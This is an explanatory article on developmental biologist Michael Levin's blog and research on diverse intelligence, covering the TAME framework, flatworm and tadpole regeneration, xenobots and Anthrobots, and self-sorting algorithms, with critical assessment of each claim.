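# Thoughtforms: Michael Levin's blog on intelligence in cells, algorithms and machines

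## The blog and its definition of intelligence

Thoughtforms is the personal blog of Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. Under the heading "Forms of life, forms of mind", Levin argues that intelligence exists in many places where few people look for it, including single cells, tissues, simple algorithms and machines, and that scientists can test for it. His field is diverse intelligence, the study of problem-solving in systems of any material or form, with or without a brain.

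Levin earned degrees in computer science and biology, then a doctorate at Harvard. He directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts and has published more than 430 peer-reviewed papers, according to a speaker biography from ACM, the computing society. McCormick recounts in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* how Levin's laboratory produced two-headed flatworms without altering their genes. The laboratory has also built biobots, which are new living forms made from unmodified frog and human cells.

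The blog was running by November 2023, when Levin posted *Starter Pack*, a reading list for newcomers to his research. At least one post, on cancer and cellular voltage, came before it. He uses the blog to publish essays on new papers, answers to readers' questions, talks, and galleries of nature photographs and AI art. The laboratory has a separate site, The Levin Lab, that lists publications, presentations, staff and popular magazine essays. Levin keeps his speculation and personal commentary on the blog, so posts often go further than the papers they are based on. The exact definitions are mostly in the papers.

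The Thoughtforms Life Podcast carries recordings of Levin's talks and of his conversations and working meetings with other researchers. In one episode, *Conversation with Nic Rouleau, part 1*, he and Rouleau, a neuroscientist, discuss free will, cybernetics and consciousness for about an hour. Levin also writes a small Substack newsletter under the handle mlevin77. There, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* outlines his hypothesis that kinds of minds, like mathematical truths, belong to a non-physical space of patterns.

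### What Levin means by intelligence

The essays are based on a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach the same goal by different means, which Levin takes from the psychologist William James. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026), a two-part article written with David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health, states the definition in its current form.

In Levin's account, a system pursues its goals in a problem space, which is the set of states it can move through. The states are positions on the floor for a rat in a maze, possible shapes for a regrowing limb, and levels of gene activity for a cell coping with a poison. Levin thinks people notice intelligence in the maze but miss it in other spaces because human senses are directed outside the body. In *Bioelectric networks*, he suggests that someone born with a tongue that could taste the bloodstream would naturally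 call the liver and kidneys intelligent.

Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees. Levin and Resnik list 26 traits that raise a system's standing, from persistence through learning, planning and language to moral agency. The minimum is persistence, which means that the system keeps working toward its goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which means that it can reach the goal from different starting points and that someone can change the goal. Consciousness is also on the list, but Levin and Resnik say they have no clear view of how or why it arises. They don't claim that goal-directed cells are intelligent in the way people are.

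Levin treats the question of how much intelligence a system has as an experimental one. Answering it requires disturbing the system and seeing what happens. Observation alone is not enough, since behaviour can look intricate or unpredictable without any problem-solving behind it. He also does not accept that finding chemistry beneath a system's behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, because chemistry underlies human decisions too. Levin and Resnik compare insisting on low-level explanation to claiming that algorithms do not exist and that programmers should work from the equations for electrons.

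### TAME as a procedure

Levin named the method TAME in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). An experimenter chooses a problem space and proposes a goal within it. For a household thermostat, the space might be the range of room temperatures and the goal 20 °C. The experimenter then introduces an obstacle, such as an open window in January. If the heating runs longer and the room returns to 20 °C, the proposed goal has passed a test. If the boiler is disconnected, a simple thermostat fails because it has no other way to heat the room.

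Levin gives the example of a dog that can reach a goal behind a fence only by first walking away from it. A system that can only move closer to its goal would get stuck at the fence. He roughly gauges intelligence in any space by how well a system uses memory and prediction to accept a temporary loss on the way to a larger gain.

The experimenter then asks which tools best predict and change the system's behaviour with the least effort and knowledge. Levin points out that nobody needs to say a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since no theory of thermos cognition improves on basic thermodynamics. Newton's laws will not predict where a live mouse goes from the top of a hill, however, and a model that includes goals will do better. He makes the practical case with pigeons, which people have trained to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Training works because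 it leaves most of the computation to the bird, whereas getting the same result by wiring into its neurons one by one would take knowledge that nobody has.

Levin ranks systems on a scale he calls persuadability, according to which tools work to change their behavior. A mechanical clock sits at the low end, because changing what it does requires understanding and altering its hardware. A thermostat sits a little higher, because its owner needs to know how to reset the target temperature but not how the device reaches it. Rewards and punishments lead a dog to revise its own goals, so a trainer doesn't need to know how the dog stores them. A person can change course on hearing a good argument, which takes almost no energy to deliver. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he says he likes the term because it is "an engineering approach". He applies the idea to medicine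 in IAI TV's interview *Michael Levin*, where he likens molecular medicine to computing in the 1940s, when programmers changed what a machine did by moving its cables, and suggests that cells may accept something closer to instructions.

An experimenter who overestimates a system's intelligence credits thermostats with hopes and dreams and predicts nothing new, while one who underestimates it micromanages parts that would have responded to a signal. Biologists have traditionally feared overestimating more, following Morgan's Canon, which tells them to avoid explanations in terms of higher mental faculties when lower ones will do. Levin considers underestimating just as serious a mistake and wants experiments, rather than assumptions, to settle how intelligent a system is. The answer still depends partly on the observer. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing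 Cognition*, Levin and Chris Fields argue that observers define problem spaces as they build models of a system, and that the system is itself one of those observers.

Persuadability ranks systems by how others can influence them. To compare what systems pursue, Levin uses the cognitive light cone, which is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can work toward. A microbe following a chemical gradient has a tiny one, since its goals concern its immediate surroundings and the next few moments. A person can devote their life to the state of the planet after their death. The cone does not measure how far a system can sense; a rat may hear and smell a good deal, but Levin doubts it can care what happens two months from now in the next town. The measure is useful because, as *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* explains, most existing measures of intelligence suit one kind of animal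 at one scale, which makes it hard to compare even an octopus with a dog, let alone either with a robot containing living tissue.

### Intelligence as search efficiency

Neither scale gives a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed one in 2025. They treat a problem as a search and ask how much cheaper the agent's search is than a blind one:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

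Blind search here means a random walk through the same problem space, with the same physical constraints and the same resources used per move. A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means its search is ten times more efficient.

Their simpler example is a *Dictyostelium* amoeba crawling toward a chemical attractant 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They first describe the problem space in five parts: the states the cell can be in, the moves it can make, the constraints on those moves, a way of scoring outcomes, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the cell's behaviour can take into account. The moves are bursts of protein growth that push out a new protrusion about every 15 seconds. The horizon is roughly one step.

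The calculation uses little of this and compares two travel times. Amoebae wandering at random spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the blind search time as distance squared divided by that rate, which gives 250 minutes (10,000 ÷ 40) to about 333 minutes (10,000 ÷ 30), or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Real amoebae following the gradient take about 100 seconds, so the ratio is 150 to 200 and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks halves the blind time and gives a K of 1.88 to 2.00. The result is fairly robust, since the amoeba is about a hundred times faster than blind search under either formula.

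K is much less reliable when the blind search is hypothetical. For flatworms that regrow their heads in a toxic barium solution, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that survival depends on adjusting the right ten genes out of 2,700. Trying every combination would take the worm's stem cells about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms need 37 days, so K is about 21. (The paper also describes the saving as "ten-billion-fold", but a K of 21 is a saving of 10²¹.) The authors call the baseline conservative because they count only genes that responded to barium. But they also assume, in effect, that only one combination works. If a million combinations would work, K falls to about 15. Nobody knows how many would work, and that number affects K more than anything measured in the worms. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede the general point that K is only as good as its null model, but argue that having to state the model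 openly is a virtue of the method.

A deeper difficulty is that a high K shows only that something has made the search short, not whether the system would find another way if something blocked the first. A marble dropped into a bowl also has a positive K, because it settles at the bottom far sooner than a random walk over the bowl's surface would. Chis-Ciure and Levin include unforeseen obstacles in their definition of intelligence, but neither calculation includes one.

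### Is the definition too broad?

Levin has met unexpected resistance to the breadth of his claims. He told Pillay (2026), writing for TIME, that he gave a talk in India to engineers with spiritual interests, and they loved the idea that cells have some degree of mind. The mood changed when he extended the idea to computers, and he ended up receiving nasty emails from a holy man.

The philosophical version of the complaint is that a definition of intelligence that covers everything can't distinguish intelligent systems from other things. Hurricanes, for example, form from many different starting conditions and hold together for days while land and wind disturb them. Read loosely, the definition would count this as plasticity and persistence, and therefore as a little intelligence. Levin's 2022 wording strengthens the objection, because he wrote that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates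 all of physics" and denied that any bright line separates cognition from physics.

Levin and Resnik draw the line at the two-trait minimum. They write that a thermostat passes but granite and diamonds do not, and they disclaim panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind. But the minimum is looser than the definition it is supposed to serve. James's definition requires different means to the same goal, whereas Levin and Resnik treat having several means as a separate, optional trait. A thermostat with one boiler therefore meets the minimum but arguably fails the definition. Requiring a second means would exclude that thermostat and probably the hurricane, but Levin would then lose his simplest example of a system with a goal.

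Levin and Resnik reply that only experiments can establish a capacity, and that a critic needs experimental evidence to deny one too. By that rule, nobody can declare the weather mindless without first trying to train it.

One could try by testing for habituation, the simplest kind of learning, in which a response fades as the same harmless stimulus repeats. A physicist could disturb a tank of heated, churning fluid in the same way a hundred times, see whether the response faded, and then see whether a different disturbance restored it. If the ordinary equations of fluid flow predicted the outcome as well as any model that included learning, the tank would belong in the same category as the clock. To that extent, the reply makes a claim about a particular system testable.

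Yet Levin does not hold the thermos to this standard. He dismisses thermos cognition because thermodynamics already explains how a thermos works, and he and Resnik report no attempt to train granite. The same reasoning applies to the weather today. Forecasters use physics, and until someone produces a goal-based model that forecasts better, there is no cognition to explain. This seems a stronger answer than inviting someone to run the experiment, because it leaves the burden of proof with whoever proposes the mind.

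Levin's broad thesis that minds are common in unfamiliar places can survive any number of failed experiments. He says that estimating another system's intelligence is also an IQ test for the observer, and that observers choose the problem space. A researcher who finds no learning may therefore have picked the wrong space, goal or timescale, and a determined believer can always propose another. Levin and Resnik would judge the thesis by whether it keeps producing discoveries, but they accept that this kind of success becomes visible only over decades, so this mostly postpones a verdict. An experimenter could make failures more informative by fixing the space, the goal, the obstacle and the rival physical model before starting, and agreeing what would count as a negative result.

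Levin and Resnik say that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give good prediction and control. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) separate the question of whether something is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether describing it that way helps. They grant that such descriptions can be shorter than mechanistic ones and can suggest hypotheses, but warn about what the descriptions may omit. On their approach, a meteorologist could find it useful to talk about a storm's goals without accepting that the storm has any. The philosopher Fred Adams makes the related charge that researchers in this field stretch words such as "learning" and "memory" until they become metaphors. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer him at length.

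Experiments have already cast doubt on some of the claims, at least for living things, which suggests that these claims are testable. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues of experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms, including bacteria and slime moulds. The reviewers found clear limits to the effect and a partial failure to replicate it. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction, but remain optimistic about the field.

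## Experiments on cells and tissues

Levin's case for intelligence in tissues depends mainly on morphogenesis, the process by which cells build and repair a body's shape. If a group of cells pursues an anatomical goal, it should be able to reach the same shape by another route when something blocks the usual one. An experimenter should also be able to change the goal without changing the genes. Experiments have provided evidence for the first prediction in tadpoles and the second in flatworms.

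### Flatworm heads

Planarian flatworms can regrow whole bodies from fragments. A middle piece with both ends cut off normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the rear. Its cells exchange electrical signals through gap junctions, protein channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. In 2010 Oviedo and colleagues, including Levin, briefly blocked these channels in the species *Dugesia japonica* and got worms with a head at each end, without altering their DNA. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review, the worms grew two heads again when researchers cut them in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues.

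The review reports that a drug that opens chloride channels also produces worms with two heads when it lowers the voltage across the cells' membranes, while a drug that raises the voltage produces worms with no head. Drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can also produce both results, so voltage is probably one of several controls.

When Durant and colleagues tried the treatment in 2017, about a quarter of the treated pieces grew two heads, and most of the others looked normal. The researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in water, and about a quarter of those pieces grew two heads. The drug had evidently changed these worms, though their anatomy, their stem cells and the main genes that mark head and tail showed no sign of it. Their bioelectric pattern, the distribution of voltages across the tissue, was different. Changing that pattern with another drug could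 make later pieces regenerate with one head again.

Levin calls this "pattern memory" and compares it to changing the setting on a thermostat, because the cells still repair the body, but to a different plan. He draws a parallel with deer, which may respond to a wound in a growing antler by growing an extra point at the same place the next year, after the whole antler has fallen off. He also notes that some planarians have very messy genomes, because they reproduce by splitting, which passes on any mutation that doesn't kill the stem cell carrying it. Yet they regenerate the right anatomy almost every time.

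Some changes of this kind are temporary. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), researchers cut the heads off another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and briefly blocked its gap junctions. Some worms grew heads shaped like those of three other species, with matching changes to the brain and the distribution of stem cells. Within weeks the heads returned to normal. If the two-headed worms' memory was rewritten, these worms seem to have kept their original memory, and the memory account does not yet explain why.

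### Tadpole faces

In 2012 Vandenberg and colleagues, also working with Levin, disturbed frog embryos so that they grew into tadpoles with deformed faces, then measured the faces as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months the jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions, taking significantly different paths from the same organs in healthy tadpoles. *Bioelectric networks* stresses this detail because organs that repeated their usual movements from the wrong starting points would have finished in the wrong places.

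*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) is about defects that do not correct themselves, and it notes that earlier work had left unclear how a tadpole detects a defect. Levin's account implies that cells compare the face they have with a stored target. Vandenberg and colleagues inferred a measuring process of this kind from the movements but did not find the mechanism.

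Newts fit even better with the definition of intelligence as reaching the same end by different means. *Bioelectric networks* describes newts with abnormally large cells, which build kidney tubules of the normal size from fewer cells. Normally, several cells cooperate to make the tube, but when the cells are huge, a single cell makes the same tube by folding its internal skeleton to bend around itself.

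### Biobots and the missing history of selection

To make a simple xenobot, researchers cut a piece of future skin from an embryo of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and leave it in a dish. The piece becomes round, grows cilia (tiny beating hairs) and swims. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* asks what a genome specifies, since the same frog DNA can lead to a tadpole or a xenobot depending on the cells' surroundings. Xenobots also heal. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* recounts an experiment in which Blackiston and colleagues cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. The wounds closed within 15 minutes, and all the xenobots survived.

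In 2021 Kriegman and colleagues put a dozen xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the cells into piles, and piles of about 50 or more cells could develop into new swimming xenobots within days. *Mind the matter* describes the result as replication. Researchers had to keep supplying loose cells, and the process lasted at most two generations with spherical xenobots and four with C-shaped ones, a design the team found with an evolutionary algorithm.

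The piles are weak evidence that xenobots have a goal, because any moving body that pushes sticky cells around will make piles. A better test would be to scatter a half-built pile and see whether the xenobots go back to it. Their makers describe xenobots in different ways. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Levin calls a xenobot a "proto-organism", Kriegman treats "xenobot" as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism", and Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" as nontechnical.

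*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes how each Anthrobot grows from a single adult human airway cell over about two weeks in a gel, then starts swimming after the researchers move it into a thinner liquid. Anthrobots are 30 to 500 micrometres across and travel at 5 to 50 micrometres a second. The researchers scratched a gap in a sheet of human neurons in a dish and added clusters of Anthrobots. Within about three days, the neurons had grown a bridge across the gap beneath the clusters. How the Anthrobots cause this is unknown, and a scratched sheet of cells is very different from an injured spinal cord.

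In a later paper, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025), Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues found that Anthrobots can heal themselves. They also found that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate based on chemical marks on DNA, falls sharply when they form an Anthrobot. This change in a biomarker is surprising, but it does not establish that the cells would live longer or work better.

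Levin thinks biobots matter because biologists' usual explanation for a trait, that ancestors with it left more offspring, doesn't work for them. Xenobots had no xenobot ancestors, so nothing can have selected them for gathering loose cells. Levin asks where the anatomy and behaviour of such new beings come from in *Ingressing Minds* (2026) and in the title of his 2025 blog essay *Platonic space*, which looks for sources besides genes and environment. His answer, a non-physical space of patterns, is a separate hypothesis. Frog embryo cells are known to be unusually flexible, so it was possible that only they could form biobots. Anthrobots strengthen the case because they were made from human cells that had spent between four and eight decades lining an airway.

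But selection did shape the cells. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin himself says that biobots contain sensors and decision-making machinery that evolved over a billion years. Airway cilia evolved to sweep mucus along, and a loose ball of cells covered in beating cilia will tend to move. Humans did not evolve to ride bicycles either, yet nobody thinks cycling needs a new kind of explanation, because legs and a sense of balance evolved for other uses. The neuron repair is harder to explain this way, but the lack of a known mechanism is only weak evidence that genes, physics and surroundings cannot explain it.

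More biobots should help to distinguish these possibilities. *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (2026) describes "neurobots", made by placing clumps of neural precursor cells inside frog tissue in the half hour before it closes into a ball. They were swimming by the third day and tended to be less round than biobots without the added cells. Experimenters can now vary the components one at a time to see how much of the behaviour each accounts for.

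### Cognitive glue

These experiments raise the question of how cells that regulate only themselves could build a face. Levin's February 2025 blog essay, *Cognitive glue*, proposes two mechanisms. Cognitive glue is anything that gets parts to work together towards goals that none of them has alone. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister and Michael Levin*, he illustrates it with a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The cells in its foot touch the lever and the cells in its gut get the food, but no single cell has both experiences, so something has to join the cells into a rat that can connect the two.

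One mechanism is shared stress. Stress here means the current error in a homeostatic loop, or how far a cell is from the state it works to maintain. Suppose a cell is in the wrong part of a developing face. It is stressed, but the cells between it and its proper place are not, so they do not move. If the misplaced cell leaks stress molecules, its neighbours become stressed too. They start to move and change, only to reduce their own stress, and this opens a path for the misplaced cell. Once it reaches its position, stress falls in all of them.

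In the other mechanism, which Levin calls memory anonymisation, cells lose track of where a signal came from. When a cell releases a molecule that binds to the outside of its neighbour, the neighbour can identify the signal as external and might ignore it. But if an injury raises the calcium level in one cell, some of that calcium can flow through a gap junction directly into the next, with nothing to show which cell was injured. The second cell cannot distinguish this trace of its neighbour's injury from a trace of its own. Cells that share traces in this way have, in effect, a common past, and it becomes difficult for one to benefit by harming another. Their cognitive light cone, Levin's measure of the largest goal a system can pursue, grows from the size of a cell towards the size of an organ.

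Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress Sharing as Cognitive Glue for Collective Intelligences*, tested the stress mechanism in a computer model. Simulated cells had to arrange themselves into a target shape, and populations that shared stress reached it faster than those that did not. Sharing also increased the distance over which cells influenced one another. The model shows that the mechanism could work, but not that embryos use it, because the programmers decided how the cells would respond to stress. To test it in tissue, researchers would need to identify the molecule that carries the stress, stop it from leaking, and check whether misplaced organs then took longer to reach their positions.

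In a passage quoted on nLab, a research wiki, Levin says that blurring the boundaries between parts increases cooperation, but he warns that societies that take this too far treat their members as disposable, much as a body treats the skin it sheds.

### Gene networks that learn by association

Levin also looks for learning inside single cells. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes whose products turn one another up or down. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2013 modelling paper, examined whether such a network could learn as Pavlov's dogs did, with a stress such as heat or a toxic chemical in place of food. Levin's group has since looked for the same ability in published models of real networks.

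The researchers first search for three suitable genes. Stimulating the first changes the activity of the third, the response gene, as food makes a dog salivate. Stimulating the second has no effect on the response gene, like a bell before training. The researchers then stimulate the first two together for a while. If stimulating the second alone now changes the response, the network has learned an association.

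Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin applied this training in 2025 to models of 29 biological networks and measured causal emergence before, during and after it. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* explains that causal emergence means a system shows stronger causal effects when described at a larger scale than when described part by part. Pigozzi and colleagues used one of several measures of it, based on how much the state of the whole network predicts about its future beyond what the separate genes predict. The measure rose by about 128% on average after training, with a standard deviation of about 81 percentage points. It also rose in randomly generated networks, but by much less.

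Levin takes this as a sign that learning makes a system more of a unified agent. The measurement supports only the narrower conclusion that training made the simulated genes' activity more integrated. A percentage rise can also look large because the starting value was small. The genes were modeled with equations, so whether a living cell's network behaves the same way remains to be tested.

### Does goal language add anything?

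The training changes the state that these networks have settled into, but leaves their wiring and equations the same. A sceptic can therefore say that "memory" here is a new name for a stable state, and that the "goal" of a flatworm's cells is a new name for feedback. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* already describes a gene-expression "memory" in this way, as a pattern with a basin of attraction, meaning that the network returns to the pattern from any state close enough to it. On this view the two-headed worm has two stable states, and the drug pushed it from one into the other. The 2015 study of flatworm head shapes also reproduced the new shapes with a computer model of cells and physical forces, in which the cells had no aims built in.

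Elizabeth Weil reports in *What Is It Like to Be a Cucumber?*, her July 2026 profile for *New York* magazine (excerpted in Rubin 2026), that critics accuse Levin of making unfalsifiable claims and stretching words until they mean nothing. Fred Adams also accuses him of stretching words, and Bourrat and Barron's distinction between useful and true descriptions also applies here.

Levin has support from other fields. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote a 2020 essay with Levin on cells as "agents with agendas". Dodig-Crnkovic, in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, treats cognition as a spectrum that runs through all of life. The mycologist Nicholas Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, cites amoebas that learned to find food by its position in an electric field, and credits the late psychologist Arthur Reber with championing cellular intelligence. The neuroscientist Nikolay Kukushkin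 makes the strongest claim about memory, saying in an interview with Middlebrooks (2025) that kidney cells form memories "in the same exact way as neurons do". His group had found that several short, spaced chemical pulses switched on a memory-related gene in these cells more strongly than one long pulse did, just as spaced study works better than cramming.

Kukushkin's result weakens part of the objection. Neurons also store things through chemistry, so if feedback and stable states disqualify a kidney cell from having a memory, they should disqualify a neuron too. The word "memory" therefore seems fair for the two-headed worms, which keep a trace of a past event and act on it later. "Goal" is harder to defend because it suggests that the cells would work around an obstacle, which the flatworm experiments did not test. The tadpoles and newts are better evidence that cells have goals.

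Levin's main reply is practical. In his Caltech talk *Nothing in biology makes sense without teleology*, he defends the language of goals by pointing to the discoveries it has allowed. He told Weil that only technology ever settles arguments, and he said in the IAI TV interview that treating tissue as something that learns offers new ways to get it to do things that nobody knows how to micromanage.

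The flatworm experiments give this reply some support. If a worm stores a plan for its body separately from the body, it makes sense to cut worms that look normal and see what they grow. Doing so revealed a change that was not visible in their anatomy. But a biologist who thought in terms of stable states could have tried the same experiment.

The best medical example is the repair of birth defects in frogs. In 2018 Pai and colleagues gave embryos exposed to nicotine an extra ion channel called HCN2, which restored much of their normal brain development. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* explains that the channel can be delivered throughout the body because it acts selectively on cells with abnormally low voltage. This is good evidence that bioelectric patterns can be a useful target for treatment, but weaker evidence for talking about goals, since a computer model of voltages led the researchers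 to HCN2.

The gene networks would provide a more direct test, because describing them as trainable suggests a treatment that a list of their chemical reactions does not. A doctor could pair a powerful drug with a harmless one until the patient's cells responded to the harmless one alone, then stop the powerful drug to avoid its side effects. If this worked in living cells, the language of learning would have led to a therapy that few people would otherwise have thought to try.

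## Sorting algorithms and the Platonic space hypothesis

Living cells are so complicated that an undiscovered mechanism could explain anything clever they do. Levin therefore looked for the same abilities in a system simple enough to rule out hidden mechanisms. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) chose sorting algorithms, the short programs that computer science students write to put a list of numbers in order. The numbers represent cells or organs finding their places along a body.

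### Numbers that sort themselves

Normally, one program with access to the whole list moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of the algorithm and ran all the copies at once. They adapted three algorithms. In their bubble sort, a cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In their insertion sort, a cell swaps only with its left neighbour, and only once everything to its left is in order. In their selection sort, a cell can swap with cells that aren't next to it. Its target position starts at the far left, and it swaps with the cell there if that cell has a larger number. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right and it repeats the comparison.

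All three versions sorted lists of 100 numbers. The bubble and insertion versions needed about as many swaps as the traditional ones, and the selection version needed 11 times as many.

The researchers then damaged some of the cells by freezing them. A frozen cell never starts a swap. Some frozen cells still move when another cell swaps with them, while others can't move at all. Lists with frozen cells often ended up slightly out of order, but the self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones. An error is a number smaller than the one on its left.

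### Does the list really backtrack?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for cases where a list became less ordered before becoming more ordered, like the detour Levin's dog takes around the fence. They measured order as the percentage of cells with a larger number than the cell on their left, counting the first cell as correct. They scored "delayed gratification" by subtracting each drop in order from the rise that followed, then dividing the result by the drop.

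The bubble sort scored 0.24 on average with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. The insertion sort's score rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and the selection sort's showed no clear trend. A system that moves at random will also backtrack sometimes, but the bubble and insertion sorts' scores rose with the number of frozen cells, so the researchers concluded that these two sorts backtrack in response to obstacles.

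A list of four numbers shows why this is doubtful. Here is a bubble sort with no frozen cells:

| List | Order, by the paper's measure | Neighbouring pairs in order | Out-of-order pairs in the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Swapping 4 and 1 lowers the paper's measure from 75% to 50%, and it then rises to 100%. That gives a delayed gratification score of 1, even though there is no obstacle. Yet the number of out-of-order pairs falls at every step. The same is true of any list sorted by bubble or insertion cells, because they only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap corrects that pair without changing the order of any other pair. By this count they never backtrack, whether or not some cells are frozen.

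Levin could reply that the dog also gets steadily closer to its food if one measures along the path around the fence. But the dog can see or smell the food and has to resist going straight for it. The cells have no such impulse to resist, since no cell has information about how ordered the list is.

The example does not explain why the scores rise with more frozen cells. The score compares dips with recoveries rather than counting backward steps, so it could also rise because the dips get shallower. Bubble cells swap only with neighbours, so they can't go around an immovable cell, although Zhang and colleagues describe cells as going around frozen ones. An immovable cell therefore splits the list in two. If each part sorts itself separately, there will usually be one error on each side of the immovable cell. The results fit this well, with 1.91 errors on average for one immovable cell, 3.72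 for two and 5.37 for three.

Selection cells can jump over immovable cells, and they left about one error per immovable cell, as one would expect if all the other cells sorted themselves around it. So the algorithm that gets past immovable cells is the one with no clear trend in delayed gratification. Movable frozen cells aren't obstacles, because their neighbours can swap with them. Delayed gratification might rise in the other two algorithms because immovable cells cut the list into shorter lists. Someone could check this by sorting the shorter lists separately and seeing whether their scores are just as high.

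### Why like cells cluster

Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm that a cell follows its "algotype". Lists that mixed two algotypes at random still sorted completely. No cell could detect its own algotype or any other cell's.

At the start, a cell had a 50% chance of matching its neighbour's algotype. The chance was 50% again at the end, because the algotypes were unrelated to the numbers being sorted. In between, it peaked at 72% for the mix of bubble and selection sort, 69% for selection and insertion, and 65% for bubble and insertion.

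As a control, the researchers labelled cells as two types but gave them all the same algorithm. The paper's text gives control peaks of 57% to 65%, but according to a caption, the control stayed close to 50%. The figures in the text may be averages of each run's highest point, which chance alone would push above 50%, while the graph averages the runs first. If the text's figures are taken at face value, the mixed lists differed from their controls by only 4 to 12 percentage points, though the researchers report that the difference is statistically significant.

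When every number is different, sorting has to break up the clusters, because each number has only one correct place. The researchers therefore tried lists with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, in which cells with the same number could stay grouped by algotype. In the two mixtures that included selection cells, the clusters now lasted to the end, at around 65% to 70%. The peaks were about as high as before, so duplicates did not clearly make the clusters stronger.

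The clustering could come from differences in speed, without cells seeking out their own type. A list of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, and a list of bubble cells about 2,450. In a mixed list, selection cells with small numbers jump to the left end while bubble cells with similar numbers are still moving there one place at a time, so the left end is mostly selection cells for a while. Zhang and colleagues accepted that this could explain the clustering, because the clusters lasted only when one algotype was much more efficient than the other.

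Clustering between bubble and insertion cells is harder to explain this way, since they need almost the same number of swaps. But they move at different times. Insertion cells near the right end have to wait for everything to their left to be sorted, while bubble cells there can start at once. This fits the early peak in clustering, about a fifth of the way through the sort. A direct test would give every cell the same algorithm and run half of them at half speed. If fast and slow cells clustered as much as the algotypes do, speed would be enough to explain the clustering. There seems to be no published test of this kind or independent replication of the study.

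Levin discussed the study in a blog post titled "What do algorithms want?". He calls tendencies like this intrinsic motivations because nobody wrote them into the algorithm. The paper is more careful, saying "There is no magic here, of course" and that everything the cells do follows from the rules. It also suggests that the clustering may aim for a particular level, such as 69%. Testing this by Levin's own method would require breaking up the clusters partway through and seeing whether they re-formed, which the researchers did not report doing.

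The study has had little detailed criticism. In a March 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays an objection from Brett Hall's podcast TokCast. Hall argues that once each number acts separately, the researchers are studying a system of interacting agents rather than the familiar algorithm, and John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection is fair for the clustering, which needs cells that act separately, but less so for delayed gratification, which the traditional algorithms also showed.

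### From algorithms to Platonic space

For Levin, the study supports one step in a much larger argument. In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (Levin, 2026), he writes that he has thought about the limits of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for about 40 years but only began talking about it publicly in 2025. He says biobots are not his only reason, and his argument starts with mathematics.

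Mathematical facts don't seem to depend on physics. Changing every physical constant at the Big Bang would not change which numbers are prime. Yet these facts affect the physical world. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years because, Levin says, prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators. A predator whose population peaks every four years could meet a 12-year cicada at every emergence, but it would meet a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years.

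Levin calls such facts "free lunches" for evolution. For example, once cells have ion channels that respond to voltage, they can act as logic gates, and the rules of logic don't have to evolve as well.

In a short talk, Levin says that these steps are hard to argue with and that they leave physicalism "dead on arrival". He is more tentative about what follows. He can't prove that the non-physical patterns form an ordered space, but he prefers to assume that they do because it gives scientists something to map. He calls it Platonic space, though, unlike Plato, he doesn't think its contents are eternal and unchanging. He suggests that mathematics may describe only the simplest patterns. Others may be goals, habits or kinds of minds, which behavioural scientists would be better equipped to study.

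On this view, bodies and machines are interfaces, or "pointers", through which the patterns take effect in the physical world, a process Levin calls ingression. In his view, brains don't produce minds, and minds relate to brains in the same way that mathematics relates to physics.

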